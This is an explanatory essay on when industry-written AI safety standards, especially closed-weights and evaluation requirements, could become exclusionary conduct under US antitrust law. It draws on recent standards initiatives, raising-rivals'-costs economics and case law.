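# AI safety standards that burden open-weight and smaller developers: when they become exclusionary conduct under antitrust law

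## Safety standards, open-weight models and the antitrust question

A private safety standard is a safety requirement written by firms or an association of firms rather than by a legislature or an agency. Such standards have long existed for electrical goods and building materials. The largest US AI developers are now working on common standards for their own products, and some of the requirements they favour would be difficult or impossible for other developers to meet.

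A safety rule might require the developer of a powerful AI model to keep the model's weights to itself. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them has the model. The rule would cost almost nothing for a company that sells access to its model over the internet, because it already keeps the weights to itself, but a company that offers its model as a download would have to withdraw that product.

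US antitrust law limits agreements among competitors, even those they believe serve the public interest, but it leaves considerable room for safety standards. It is hard to say when a standard becomes exclusionary conduct, which weakens or removes rivals by means other than offering buyers a better or cheaper product. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI safety standard is exclusionary, so any answer has to draw on cases about other industries.

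### Open and closed models

A model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers and a much smaller amount of code to run it. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and can change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning).

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Because every request passes through that company's computers, the company can log or block requests, suspend accounts, or swap in a corrected model overnight. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and modify them. A hospital can use such a model without sending patient records to an outside company, and can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot take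 back copies of the old one. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since many developers publish weights but keep the training data and training code private, though policy debates often use the two interchangeably.

If a standard requires developers to monitor how people use a model after release, or to cut off dangerous users, an open-weight developer cannot comply for copies running on other people's machines, however much it spends. Any developer with enough money can meet a requirement to hire an outside auditor, but the fee weighs most on firms that have little. A rich company that publishes its weights can therefore fail to meet a monitoring rule, and a start-up can be unable to afford an audit even if its model is closed.

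The danger of openly releasing a model's weights depends on the marginal risk, meaning the risk that release adds beyond what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. Researchers disagree about how large this risk is, and its size bears directly on whether a rule requiring closed weights has a sound technical basis.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A violation requires at least two independent parties, but their agreement can be quite informal. Labs make an agreement when they jointly adopt a rule and undertake to follow it, but not when each decides separately to keep its weights closed, even if their policies look alike.

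Section 2 forbids monopolization by a single firm, along with attempts and conspiracies to monopolize. To prove monopolization, a plaintiff has to show that the firm has monopoly power, meaning a high degree of power to hold price above, or quality below, the competitive level. The plaintiff must also show that the firm won or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, not just by offering a better product. Section 2 is hard to apply to AI at the moment because a plaintiff would struggle to name one lab as the monopolist. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes the two companies as fierce competitors for customers. A challenge to a joint standard would more naturally rest on Section 1.

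Much then depends on whether the court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason. Under the per se rule, agreements that almost always hurt buyers, such as price fixing, are unlawful without proof of their effects. A developer that a standard shuts out might call the standard a group boycott, meaning a joint refusal to deal with a rival. Courts once condemned boycotts per se fairly readily, but in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) the Supreme Court limited that approach largely to cases where the boycotting firms have market power or control something a rival needs to compete. Safety standards also do a lot of good for buyers, who cannot test complicated products themselves. A court would therefore very probably apply the rule of reason.

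The rule of reason is the court's weighing of a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits, in steps that shift the burden of proof between the parties. The Supreme Court set out three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), and the closed-weights rule shows how they would work:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in a defined market. Evidence of higher prices, lower output or worse quality will do. So will proof that the defendants have market power, together with some evidence that the restraint harms competition. An open-weight developer that proved only its own lost sales would fail at this point.
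2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must offer a procompetitive reason for the restraint. The labs might argue that customers will buy more AI products if they trust them, and that misuse of downloaded models destroys the trust. The plaintiff can answer that this is pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one.
3. If the reason holds up, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less restrictive alternative, another rule that would serve the same legitimate aim with less harm to competition. For example, the standard could allow a developer to publish weights once an outside laboratory has tested the model for dangerous abilities, and forbid release only when a model fails.

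Some courts balance the harms against the benefits if the case is still undecided after the third step. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge much the same conduct under its own statute, and injured companies can sue for three times their damages.

### The planned standards body

The subject stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expected most of the money to come from industry, partly because large-scale testing takes a lot of computing power. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers. That month the Trump administration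 was considering a similar independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the three labs went ahead on their own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported in late September that they planned to build the body without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models), and the labs hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. That target, reported in September, appears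 to be the latest public information on its status.

As Stan describes the plan, the body would write rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The founders have not set out its enforcement powers. The reported plan contains no rule on open weights and no special terms for small members. Of these subjects, testing before release is the most likely to affect open-weight models. Any model that the public can download will fail a test of whether its developer can stop misuse after release, but it may well pass a test of its own dangerous abilities.

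The AI body would resemble FINRA only loosely. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The AI body would have no such supervisor, and no law would require anyone to join. Its standards would have force only if customers, cloud providers, insurers or governments insisted on them. Judges have sometimes held that close securities regulation displaces antitrust law, but three competitors writing rules on their own authority, without a supervisor, could not make that argument.

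Other companies objected early. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He questioned who writes the guardrails for AI and who gets to take part, but did not dispute that AI needs them. An antitrust plaintiff would ask similar questions about the procedure behind a standard. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, itself one of the top companies, also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

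Anyone who sued over the body's standards now would have little to challenge. A plaintiff needs to identify a rule, or at least a settled agreement, that has harmed them or is about to.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, while the first agreement was still being planned, Trump and six technology executives signed a second, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The document has two pages, including one for signatures.

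Under its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes what they find. The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety.

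The accord carries no penalties. The officials and executives announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and "morally binding" was Trump's own description. He told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The companies already do some of what they promised, or had promised it before (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The same report quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern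 California, who doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

The accord could violate antitrust law even though it has no penalties and the president signed it. Competitors can violate Section 1 through a promise that no court would enforce, and only Congress can exempt them from the Sherman Act. But an antitrust case against the accord as it stands would be weak, because the signers took on duties for themselves, and the published terms neither require them to refuse to deal with companies that stayed out nor prohibit open weights.

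The duties to monitor a model during deployment and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" would be troublesome for open-weight developers if they became a condition of doing business. A developer can meet both duties for a model that runs on its own servers, but not for a copy that someone else has downloaded and retrained. The six companies, all very large, would decide at their regular meetings whether to read the clauses strictly enough to cover such copies. Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as a start, so more detailed standards may follow.

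### The argument over open weights

Amodei argues against releasing the weights of powerful models because, as Axios summarises it, the developer can then no longer revoke access, update the safety guardrails or prevent misuse. The first claim is true, since a developer cannot revoke access to a file that thousands of people have copied. Supporters of open weights mostly accept this description but value the result, because no single company can then control who uses the model or how. The two sides disagree about how much harm follows and whether the benefits are worth it.

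OpenAI's position is less clear. A spokesperson called open source part of "democratizing access" but placed it within a national framework, and the company has not said how that framework would treat open models. OpenAI also has an open model, which would weaken any claim that it wants to eliminate all open models. Its strongest warnings are about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. US officials accuse Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American systems cheaply. Open-model advocates worry that a crackdown on it would restrict open-weight models in general, including those made without distillation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a serious problem for research.

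David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that heavier scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, because rules meant to improve safety would entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points to the timing of the big US labs' warnings, which come as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. This is fair grounds for suspicion, and a plaintiff would certainly use it as evidence of pretext, but it does not show that the warnings are false. A firm can profit from a good rule, so a court would still have to examine the technical reasons for it.

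The capture argument also has a legal weakness as the basis for a lawsuit, because Sacks was talking about government rules. Courts generally protect companies from antitrust liability for trying to persuade the government, even when they hope to hurt their rivals. Three labs that ask Congress to restrict open weights therefore face much less antitrust risk than three labs that write the restriction themselves and get their business partners to apply it.

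On 12 September, Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it. Three days later, at Georgetown University, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he gave this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His remarks show how the head of one enforcement agency thinks, but they are not FTC policy.

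Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a harsher phrase to the administration without naming an official. The phrase does not appear in Godoy's report of the Georgetown remarks, so there is no good reason to attribute it to Ferguson. It referred to a broad exemption that AI companies had sought from Congress and federal regulators. Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

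The dispute over an antitrust exemption only partly overlaps with the open-weight question. An agreement to slow down limits the participants' own output, and the worry is that customers get less from all of them at once. A closed-weights standard may leave that output unchanged and affect only outsiders. A broadly worded exemption could protect both the agreement and the standard.

In September 2025 Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that a truly open model can, "if done correctly", help competition because it gives other companies "a key piece of input into AI products". Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reports that she also said building on open models removes a significant barrier to entry for start-ups. In the same speech, which Godoy covered for Reuters, she named "exclusionary behavior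 that forecloses access to key inputs and distribution channels" as a legitimate area for antitrust inquiry. Together, these remarks suggest a theory of harm that covers not only the developer whose model disappears but also the small companies that would have built products on it, and their customers, who would have less choice. The speech does not bind courts or Slater's successors.

By April 2026 Omeed Assefi was the division's acting head. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports him saying that he wanted America to be a giant in AI and also wanted to be sure that companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Companies had little official advice on what the law allowed. The two agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and they spent the spring of 2026 collecting public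 comments, including Abbott's *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), on whether to write new ones. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could handle safety cooperation among AI companies or whether it needed special protection.

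## How a standard can raise rivals' costs

A lab that helps write a safety standard may benefit from making it expensive, even though the lab will normally have to comply with it too. Economists explained in the early 1980s that a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule holds back its competitors enough to let the firm charge more.

Raising rivals' costs means gaining power over price by making it more expensive for competitors to produce or sell. A firm that makes a competitor's business more expensive but still cannot charge its own customers more than before has hurt the competitor without gaining power over price.

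*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) presented the strategy as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up and then raises its price to recover the money. Predatory pricing is risky because the large firm sells more than its rival and so loses money faster, and the later profits may never come. Raising a rival's costs need not involve an initial loss. A rival with higher costs soon cuts its output, and the firm can then raise its price or take more of the market, even if the rival never leaves. The threat is also more believable, because the firm has good reason to carry it out and often cannot reverse it afterwards.

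In 1914, according to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers. Alcoa was not buying electricity from these utilities. It wanted to raise its rivals' costs so that it could charge more for aluminium.

Product standards have been part of the theory of raising rivals' costs from the beginning. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator". A rule requiring closed weights could exclude open-weight developers at little cost to a lab that already keeps its weights closed.

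They also thought courts would often find these cases easier than predatory pricing cases, where a judge has to weigh a period of low prices for buyers against later harm. Higher costs generally mean higher prices from the start. But a safety standard is harder to judge than most cost-raising conduct, because it may give buyers a better product along with the higher price.

### When a stricter standard pays

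Take a leading firm that can influence how strict a standard is. Call the strictness *a* and the firm's output *Q*. P(Q, a) is the price at which the firm can sell Q units under a standard of that strictness, and C(Q, a) is its total cost of producing them. Its profit is

P(Q, a) × Q − C(Q, a)

The price depends on *a* because the standard also affects rivals. If a stricter standard makes them produce less, some of their customers turn to the leading firm, which can then sell the same quantity at a higher price.

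Now tighten the standard slightly and keep Q where it was. The firm's revenue rises by Q times the increase in price, and its costs rise by whatever it spends on compliance. It comes out ahead if the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost. Dividing both by Q gives the condition:

∂P/∂a > (1/Q) × ∂C/∂a

A stricter standard increases the leading firm's profit if it raises the price at which the firm can sell its present output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. This condition is sufficient because the firm may then change its output, but would do so only to increase its profit further.

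According to *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), a standard is more likely to be profitable for the leading firm if it cuts rivals' supply sharply and adds little to the leading firm's average cost. It also helps if neither customers nor rivals respond much to price changes, because a given cut in supply then raises the price more.

Suppose a leading firm and many small firms sell the same AI service by monthly subscription. At $9 a month, the leader has 100 million subscribers and the small firms have 50 million in total. Each subscription costs the leader $4 a month to serve, so it earns $500 million a month. For each $1 increase in price, customers would cancel 10 million subscriptions and the small firms would be willing to supply 10 million more.

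A new safety standard then adds $3 to the small firms' cost of serving each subscriber and $1 to the leader's. At the old price, the small firms would supply 30 million fewer subscriptions. If the leader keeps 100 million subscribers, the price has to rise by $1.50 to close the gap, because each $1 increase closes it by 20 million. The leader now takes in $1.50 more per subscription and spends $1 more, which raises its profit to $550 million. It can do slightly better by expanding to 105 million subscribers at a price of $10.25.

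The table shows the result after the leader has chosen its best output, for three different costs to the leader. The standard adds $3 to the small firms' cost in all three cases.

| | No standard | Standard costs leader nothing | Standard costs leader $1 | Standard costs leader $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $9.00 | $9.75 | $10.25 | $10.75 |
| Leader's subscribers | 100 million | 115 million | 105 million | 95 million |
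| Small firms' subscribers | 50 million | 27.5 million | 32.5 million | 37.5 million |
| Leader's monthly profit | $500 million | $661 million | $551 million | $451 million |

When the standard costs the leader $2, the condition fails because $2 is more than $1.50, so the leader would be better off without the standard. The small firms stay in business throughout. In the $1 case, customers lose about $180 million a month, roughly three and a half times what the leader gains. The example leaves out any safety benefit, which could offset some or all of that loss.

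When the rival product is an open-weight model, its developer may charge nothing, and the small firms are the other companies that download the model and sell access to it. They compete with one another, so their prices should stay fairly close to the cost of computing. Some customers also run the model on their own machines. Both alternatives limit what a closed lab can charge, and a closed-weights rule would deprive these companies and customers of the next model.

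Salop and Scheffman showed in 1986 that raising rivals' costs can lower the price if the leading firm already had power over it and the standard makes the remaining rivals more responsive to price changes. The rivals can even gain if the leading firm cuts its own output enough. Their 1983 paper noted that a rule which burdens every firm equally can increase the whole industry's profits if something keeps new firms out, customers are not very sensitive to price, and the rule raises the cost of an extra unit by more than it raises average cost. An excluded developer would therefore not have to show that the labs behind a standard had escaped its burden.

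The theory also doesn't require a single dominant firm. In the published version of the later paper, Salop and Scheffman (1987) concluded that the strategy does not necessarily require classical market power, meaning a firm's ability to move the price by changing its own output. Even a firm too small to do that gains when a rule raises its competitors' costs and the market price. The theory therefore fits an industry in which several large labs compete, although a court would still want proof of market power or actual harm to customers.

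### Costs that do not grow with use

In the example above, the standard made each subscription more expensive. Many safety requirements would instead cost a fixed sum, which a developer pays once no matter how many people use the model.

Suppose a standard requires a $10 million outside evaluation before each release. One evaluation costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a firm with $20 million. If both firms release two models a year, the large one spends 0.2% of its revenue on evaluations and the small one spends all of it.

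The $10 million evaluation raises the small firm's costs but will not necessarily change its price. The firm has already spent the money by the time it sets its price, and serving one more customer costs the same as before. If it was already charging its most profitable price, that price stays the same and only its profit falls. A higher fixed cost therefore raises the price only if it makes some firms leave the market or keeps others from entering. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) added in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* that firms may also give up plans to expand in a growing market.

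AI developers can leave the market gradually. The evaluation cost in this example doesn't depend on how much a model is used, but it recurs with every release, so a small developer can save money by releasing models less often. Its old model stays on the market but holds down competitors' prices less as their models improve.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a firm can profit from a higher fixed cost even when it pays as much as its rivals or more. If two identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist would earn 2.25 times what each firm earns. If each earns $40 million, the monopolist would earn $90 million. A rule that costs each firm $40 million would eliminate both firms' profits, so one would exit and the other would earn $50 million after paying for compliance. Customers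 would then pay a margin over production cost that is 50% larger than before.

The firm that stays would accept any compliance cost below $50 million to get this result. The cost may not need to reach $40 million. If the rival is convinced that the other firm will stay and produce as much as a monopolist would, the most it can earn is $22.5 million, so a cost just above that would make it leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that the rival should be convinced, because it would be foolish for a firm to raise everyone's costs and then leave. They also show that a slightly less efficient firm can drive out a more efficient one this way. But their result depends on a firm leaving, and if the rival has other income and stays, the first firm ends up poorer.

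The firm with $10 billion in revenue could pay for one evaluation by raising prices 0.1%, if its sales did not fall. The disappearance of one competitor with $20 million in revenue would probably not let it raise prices even that much. The disappearance of a hundred such competitors might, and so might that of one open-weight developer whose model millions of people use through other companies, because a developer's effect on prices depends on how much people use its model, not on its revenue.

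The same developer would have particular trouble paying for the evaluation. A closed lab that expects a billion paid requests can recover $10 million by adding one cent to each. A developer that gives its weights away receives nothing when someone runs the model on another company's computers, so it can't recover the cost this way. It could use income from another business, such as selling chips or cloud services, or find a donor. The companies that host the model could also contribute, but each would prefer the others to pay, since all of them can download it afterwards. The developer could recover the cost by charging for each use, but it would lose the free distribution that attracted many of its users. Large companies that publish weights can probably find the money, but an independent laboratory or a university group may well be unable to.

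### The coal wage in *Pennington*

The best-known example of the theory is *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a U.S. Supreme Court case about wages. The trustees of the miners' welfare fund sued the partners of a small coal company for royalties under a 1950 national wage agreement. The partners replied that the union and certain large mine operators had conspired to get rid of small companies like theirs.

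The partners alleged that the union and the large operators wanted to end overproduction in the coal industry, and that the union would impose the terms of the 1950 agreement on all companies, even those that could not afford them. They also alleged that the conspirators had refused to lease coal land to non-union companies, cut prices to drive small companies out of part of the market, and persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies supplying the government.

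*Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*, Oliver Williamson's 1968 article on the case, explains why mine owners would want to pay higher wages. The large operators had machines, and the small mines relied much more on labour, so the same wage increase added more to the cost of a ton of coal from a small mine. Suppose, for illustration, that a small mine needs one hour of labour per ton and a mechanized mine needs 24 minutes. A wage increase of $1 an hour adds $1 to the small mine's cost per ton and 40 cents to the large mine's. If the price of coal rises by more than 40 cents a ton, the large operator earns more per ton than before.

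A jury found against the union. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it makes a deal with one group of employers to impose a wage on others. But it sent the case back because the jury instructions had allowed jurors to find a conspiracy based only on the lobbying of public officials, which antitrust law permits. The Court did not decide whether the alleged conspiracy had happened.

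An AI safety standard could work in a similar way, because every developer would face the same rule but the burden would depend on how each one produces and distributes its models. A uniform rule is hardest on firms that work differently from the leaders, such as small mines that used a lot of labour or open-weight developers that give up control of their copies. A union could also enforce the wage by striking. As Hviid and Olczak note, inflating wages would not hurt rivals if they could easily hire other workers at the old rate. The planned standards body for frontier AI has no comparable way to pressure companies that stay out, so its standards would raise their costs only if cloud providers or other business partners insisted on them.

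A safety standard could also affect buyers differently than a higher wage did. The higher wage benefited the miners who kept their jobs, but it did not improve the coal. An evaluation might find a dangerous fault in a model and lead its developer to fix it, which could benefit even people who never use the model. An economist who applied Williamson's analysis to a safety standard without counting these gains would be assuming that they don't exist, which is the point in dispute.

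A small mine with enough money could buy machines and go on selling the same coal, but an open-weight developer that complied with a closed-weights rule would be selling a different product.

A standard that applied only to the most powerful models would exempt most start-ups. Its costs would fall mainly on the leading labs and the few open-weight developers close behind them. Small companies that build products on open-weight models could still suffer if the best of those models disappeared.

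### From higher costs to power over price

Krattenmaker and Salop turned the theory into a two-part test for courts. A court would first decide whether a firm's conduct "unavoidably and significantly" increases its competitors' costs and, if so, whether those higher costs enable the firm to raise its price above the competitive level. They expected few claims of exclusion to pass both parts.

Their article deals mainly with a firm that persuades a supplier not to serve the firm's competitors. It largely leaves aside agreements among competitors, such as an AI standard that several labs write together, but such a standard could affect outsiders through suppliers in much the same way. A developer refused by one cloud provider would look for another, and its costs would unavoidably rise only if the remaining providers charged more or offered worse service.

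Krattenmaker and Salop offered a way to estimate the increase in rivals' costs. Suppose the labs behind a standard rent 20% of all cloud computing capacity, leaving 80% open to everyone else. Providers that control 28% of capacity, including the labs' 20%, then stop serving developers without a safety certificate. The outsiders lose 8 of their 80 percentage points, or a tenth of the capacity open to them. If no new capacity appears and the outsiders cut their use roughly in proportion to the price, they will pay about 10% more for computing. If computing makes up half of their costs, their total costs will rise by about 5%. Krattenmaker and Salop mentioned 5% as a possible threshold for concern. They took the figure from the Justice Department's merger guidelines of the time, but accepted that others might prefer a different one.

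By the same arithmetic, a standard can be harmless. If computing made up only a tenth of the outsiders' costs, the increase would be 1%. If other providers could quickly add capacity, it might be close to zero.

Higher costs for outsiders do not by themselves show that anyone has power over price. Whether anyone does depends on how much of the market the outsiders supplied and how hard the remaining firms compete. Krattenmaker and Salop accept that if the firms excluding rivals still compete vigorously with one another, the excluded firms may be hurt while customers are not. This is a serious problem for a case against the large AI labs. Losing open-weight competitors might not raise prices at all if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would undercut each other anyway, but it could raise them considerably if open-weight models are what keeps the price of routine AI work down. A plaintiff would need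 evidence about particular markets to show which is true.

Another objection is that the victims could pay to avoid exclusion, but paying would also raise their costs. Krattenmaker and Salop discuss the appliance shop Klor's, which accused a larger shop, Broadway-Hale, of getting manufacturers to boycott it. Suppose that a manufacturer used to sell an appliance to Klor's for $200 and that Broadway-Hale now offers the manufacturer $50 for each one it does not sell to Klor's. The manufacturer will want at least $250 from Klor's to keep selling, so Klor's can avoid the boycott only by paying more for its stock. Similarly, a small developer that buys an expensive certificate can stay in the market, but at a higher cost. Its customers would benefit if it stayed and could help it pay, but there are too many of them to organise, and each can leave the paying to others.

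### Objections, and the case for minimum quality

Almost every quality standard costs some rivals more than others. Fire codes cost builders who use wood more than those who use concrete, and an accuracy requirement costs more for a company whose product is inaccurate. If unequal cost were enough for a lawsuit, almost any standard could be challenged. Courts had been moving away from such complaints when Wesley Liebeler wrote about Krattenmaker and Salop's theory. He noted that the Supreme Court had turned decisively towards an antitrust policy based on efficiency, under which private plaintiffs usually lost unless they could show injury to competition in the market.

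Krattenmaker and Salop can reply that a rule fails their test only if it also creates power over price, so a rule that merely inconveniences a competitor passes. That answers much of the objection, but a good safety rule can remove a cheap, dangerous product and raise the price of what remains. It would then fail their test even though customers were better off, unless the court also considered the improvement in quality.

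Scheffman himself came to doubt how much the theory could do in court. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, he concluded that economists had not persuaded lawyers and judges that they could tell when a firm with market power was doing "too much" of what firms normally do to compete, especially introducing new products, expanding and pricing. His doubt applies less to a joint standard, since competitors do not normally decide together what other companies may sell. But courts would have just as much trouble deciding when a standard requires too much safety.

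Other sceptics doubt that firms would pay for an exclusionary standard. If OpenAI spent heavily to get a strict rule adopted, Google and Anthropic would also benefit from the higher prices. Each of the three would prefer to let the others do the work, and perhaps none would do enough. This free-riding is an obstacle when a rule is expensive to write and promote. It matters much less for compliance costs, because each firm must bear its own and can compare the rise in price with the rise in its average cost. A standards body with paying members also reduces the problem by sharing the expense among those who expect to benefit. Firms that sincerely want a safety standard need the same arrangement, so its existence is weak evidence of their motives.

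The most substantial counterargument is that a minimum quality standard can keep reliable sellers in the market. Hayne Leland's 1979 article *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* analyzes such standards in markets where only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Suppose a reliable AI service is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $80 to provide, while an unreliable one is worth $40 and costs $30. If half the services are reliable and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay no more than the average value, $70. Reliable firms cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only the unreliable service remains. A standard that bans the unreliable service brings the reliable firms back, and each sale then creates $20 of value over cost instead of $10.

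In Leland's model, a standard is more likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, when good quality is cheap to provide and when few buyers want the low-quality version. The last condition may not hold for AI, because plenty of users are content with a cheap model that is good enough for sorting emails or summarising documents. A standard designed for the most demanding uses could take that model away from them. Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard may set it too low but is more likely to set it too high, because established sellers gain from restricting supply and do not bear the losses of the buyers they no longer serve.

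Uri Ronnen's 1991 article *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* finds that a minimum standard can benefit buyers even when they can judge quality perfectly well. In his model, firms pay a fixed cost to improve their products. One firm chooses high quality and the other stays well below it, because firms compete less on price when their products are very different. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve. The higher-quality firm also improves, but by less, so the products become more alike and price competition gets stronger. If the standard is set at the right level, buyers get better products at lower prices for their quality, and more people buy. The higher-quality firm earns less than it did before. A leading lab that expected this to happen would have a commercial reason to oppose the standard, although it might still support it out of concern about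 safety.

Ronnen's model and Hviid and Olczak's model both involve fixed costs but lead to opposite conclusions, mainly because the weaker firm stays in the market in Ronnen's and leaves in Hviid and Olczak's. A moderate evaluation requirement could have the effect Ronnen describes if small developers can afford it and their models become more reliable. If compliance cost more, the same requirement could leave the large labs with fewer competitors. A closed-weights rule fits Ronnen's model poorly because an open-weight developer cannot meet it by spending more on quality.

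## What closed weights, evaluations, compute rules and access controls cost smaller developers

Only some AI safety rules hurt small firms, although critics often claim that all of them do. A start-up that sells access to a closed model can comply with a closed-weights rule for free, and the three US states with comprehensive frontier AI laws exempt every company with $500 million or less in annual revenue from the most expensive duties.

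The requirements most likely to matter are closed weights, evaluations, duties that begin above a certain amount of training compute, and controls on who may use a model. Some raise a developer's costs, and others take its product off the market no matter how much it is willing to spend.

### Closed weights

An explicit ban on publishing weights would stop a large company like Alibaba from openly releasing its next Qwen model, just as it would stop a university group.

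A standard can have the same result without mentioning weights, if it imposes duties that only the host of a model can perform, such as withdrawing a dangerous model or monitoring its use. An open-weight developer could try to comply for the copies it does not run by asking download sites to delete the file and writing a licence that obliges other hosts to keep logs. A large cloud company would probably obey, but the developer could not know whether everyone else did. The developer can also publish a version with better safeguards, but the people most likely to misuse the model have no reason to install it.

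Small differences in wording can therefore decide whether an open-weight developer is able to comply. It can meet a duty to monitor "the service you operate", but not a duty to monitor "the model". *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues against treating AI as either open or closed, because each component of a system can be more or less open. It lists model weights and operational control as separate components. A rule that requires operational control over every copy of a model ties the two together again, and in effect requires closed weights.

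The developer could comply by closing its model, but it would then have to pay for the computers that its users now provide. Suppose people process a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day with the model, mostly on other companies' machines, at a computing cost of 20 cents per million tokens. Hosting all that use would cost the developer $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. It could charge for the service, but it would lose customers who chose the model to keep their data in-house.

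A closed-weights rule would also hurt companies that build on open weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone, although many are probably experiments that nobody sells. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the companies able to sell access to open-weight models range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists like Together AI and Fireworks. A start-up with its own closed model has to compete with their low prices, so the rule might help it.

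### Evaluations

Under an evaluation requirement, a developer must test its model, or have others test it, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The testing may include red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave, and an audit of the company's safety practices. Any developer with enough money can comply, unless passing requires something that only a company hosting the model can do.

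Running a standard set of tests is fairly cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HELM, a broad set of tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 for each model accessed through a paid service. The total for 30 models was about $100,000. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, cost more. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, one project spent $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models, or about $4,400 per model. Statistically reliable results can require eight or more repetitions, and eight would cost around $36,000 per model, which a company that can afford to train a large model can also afford.

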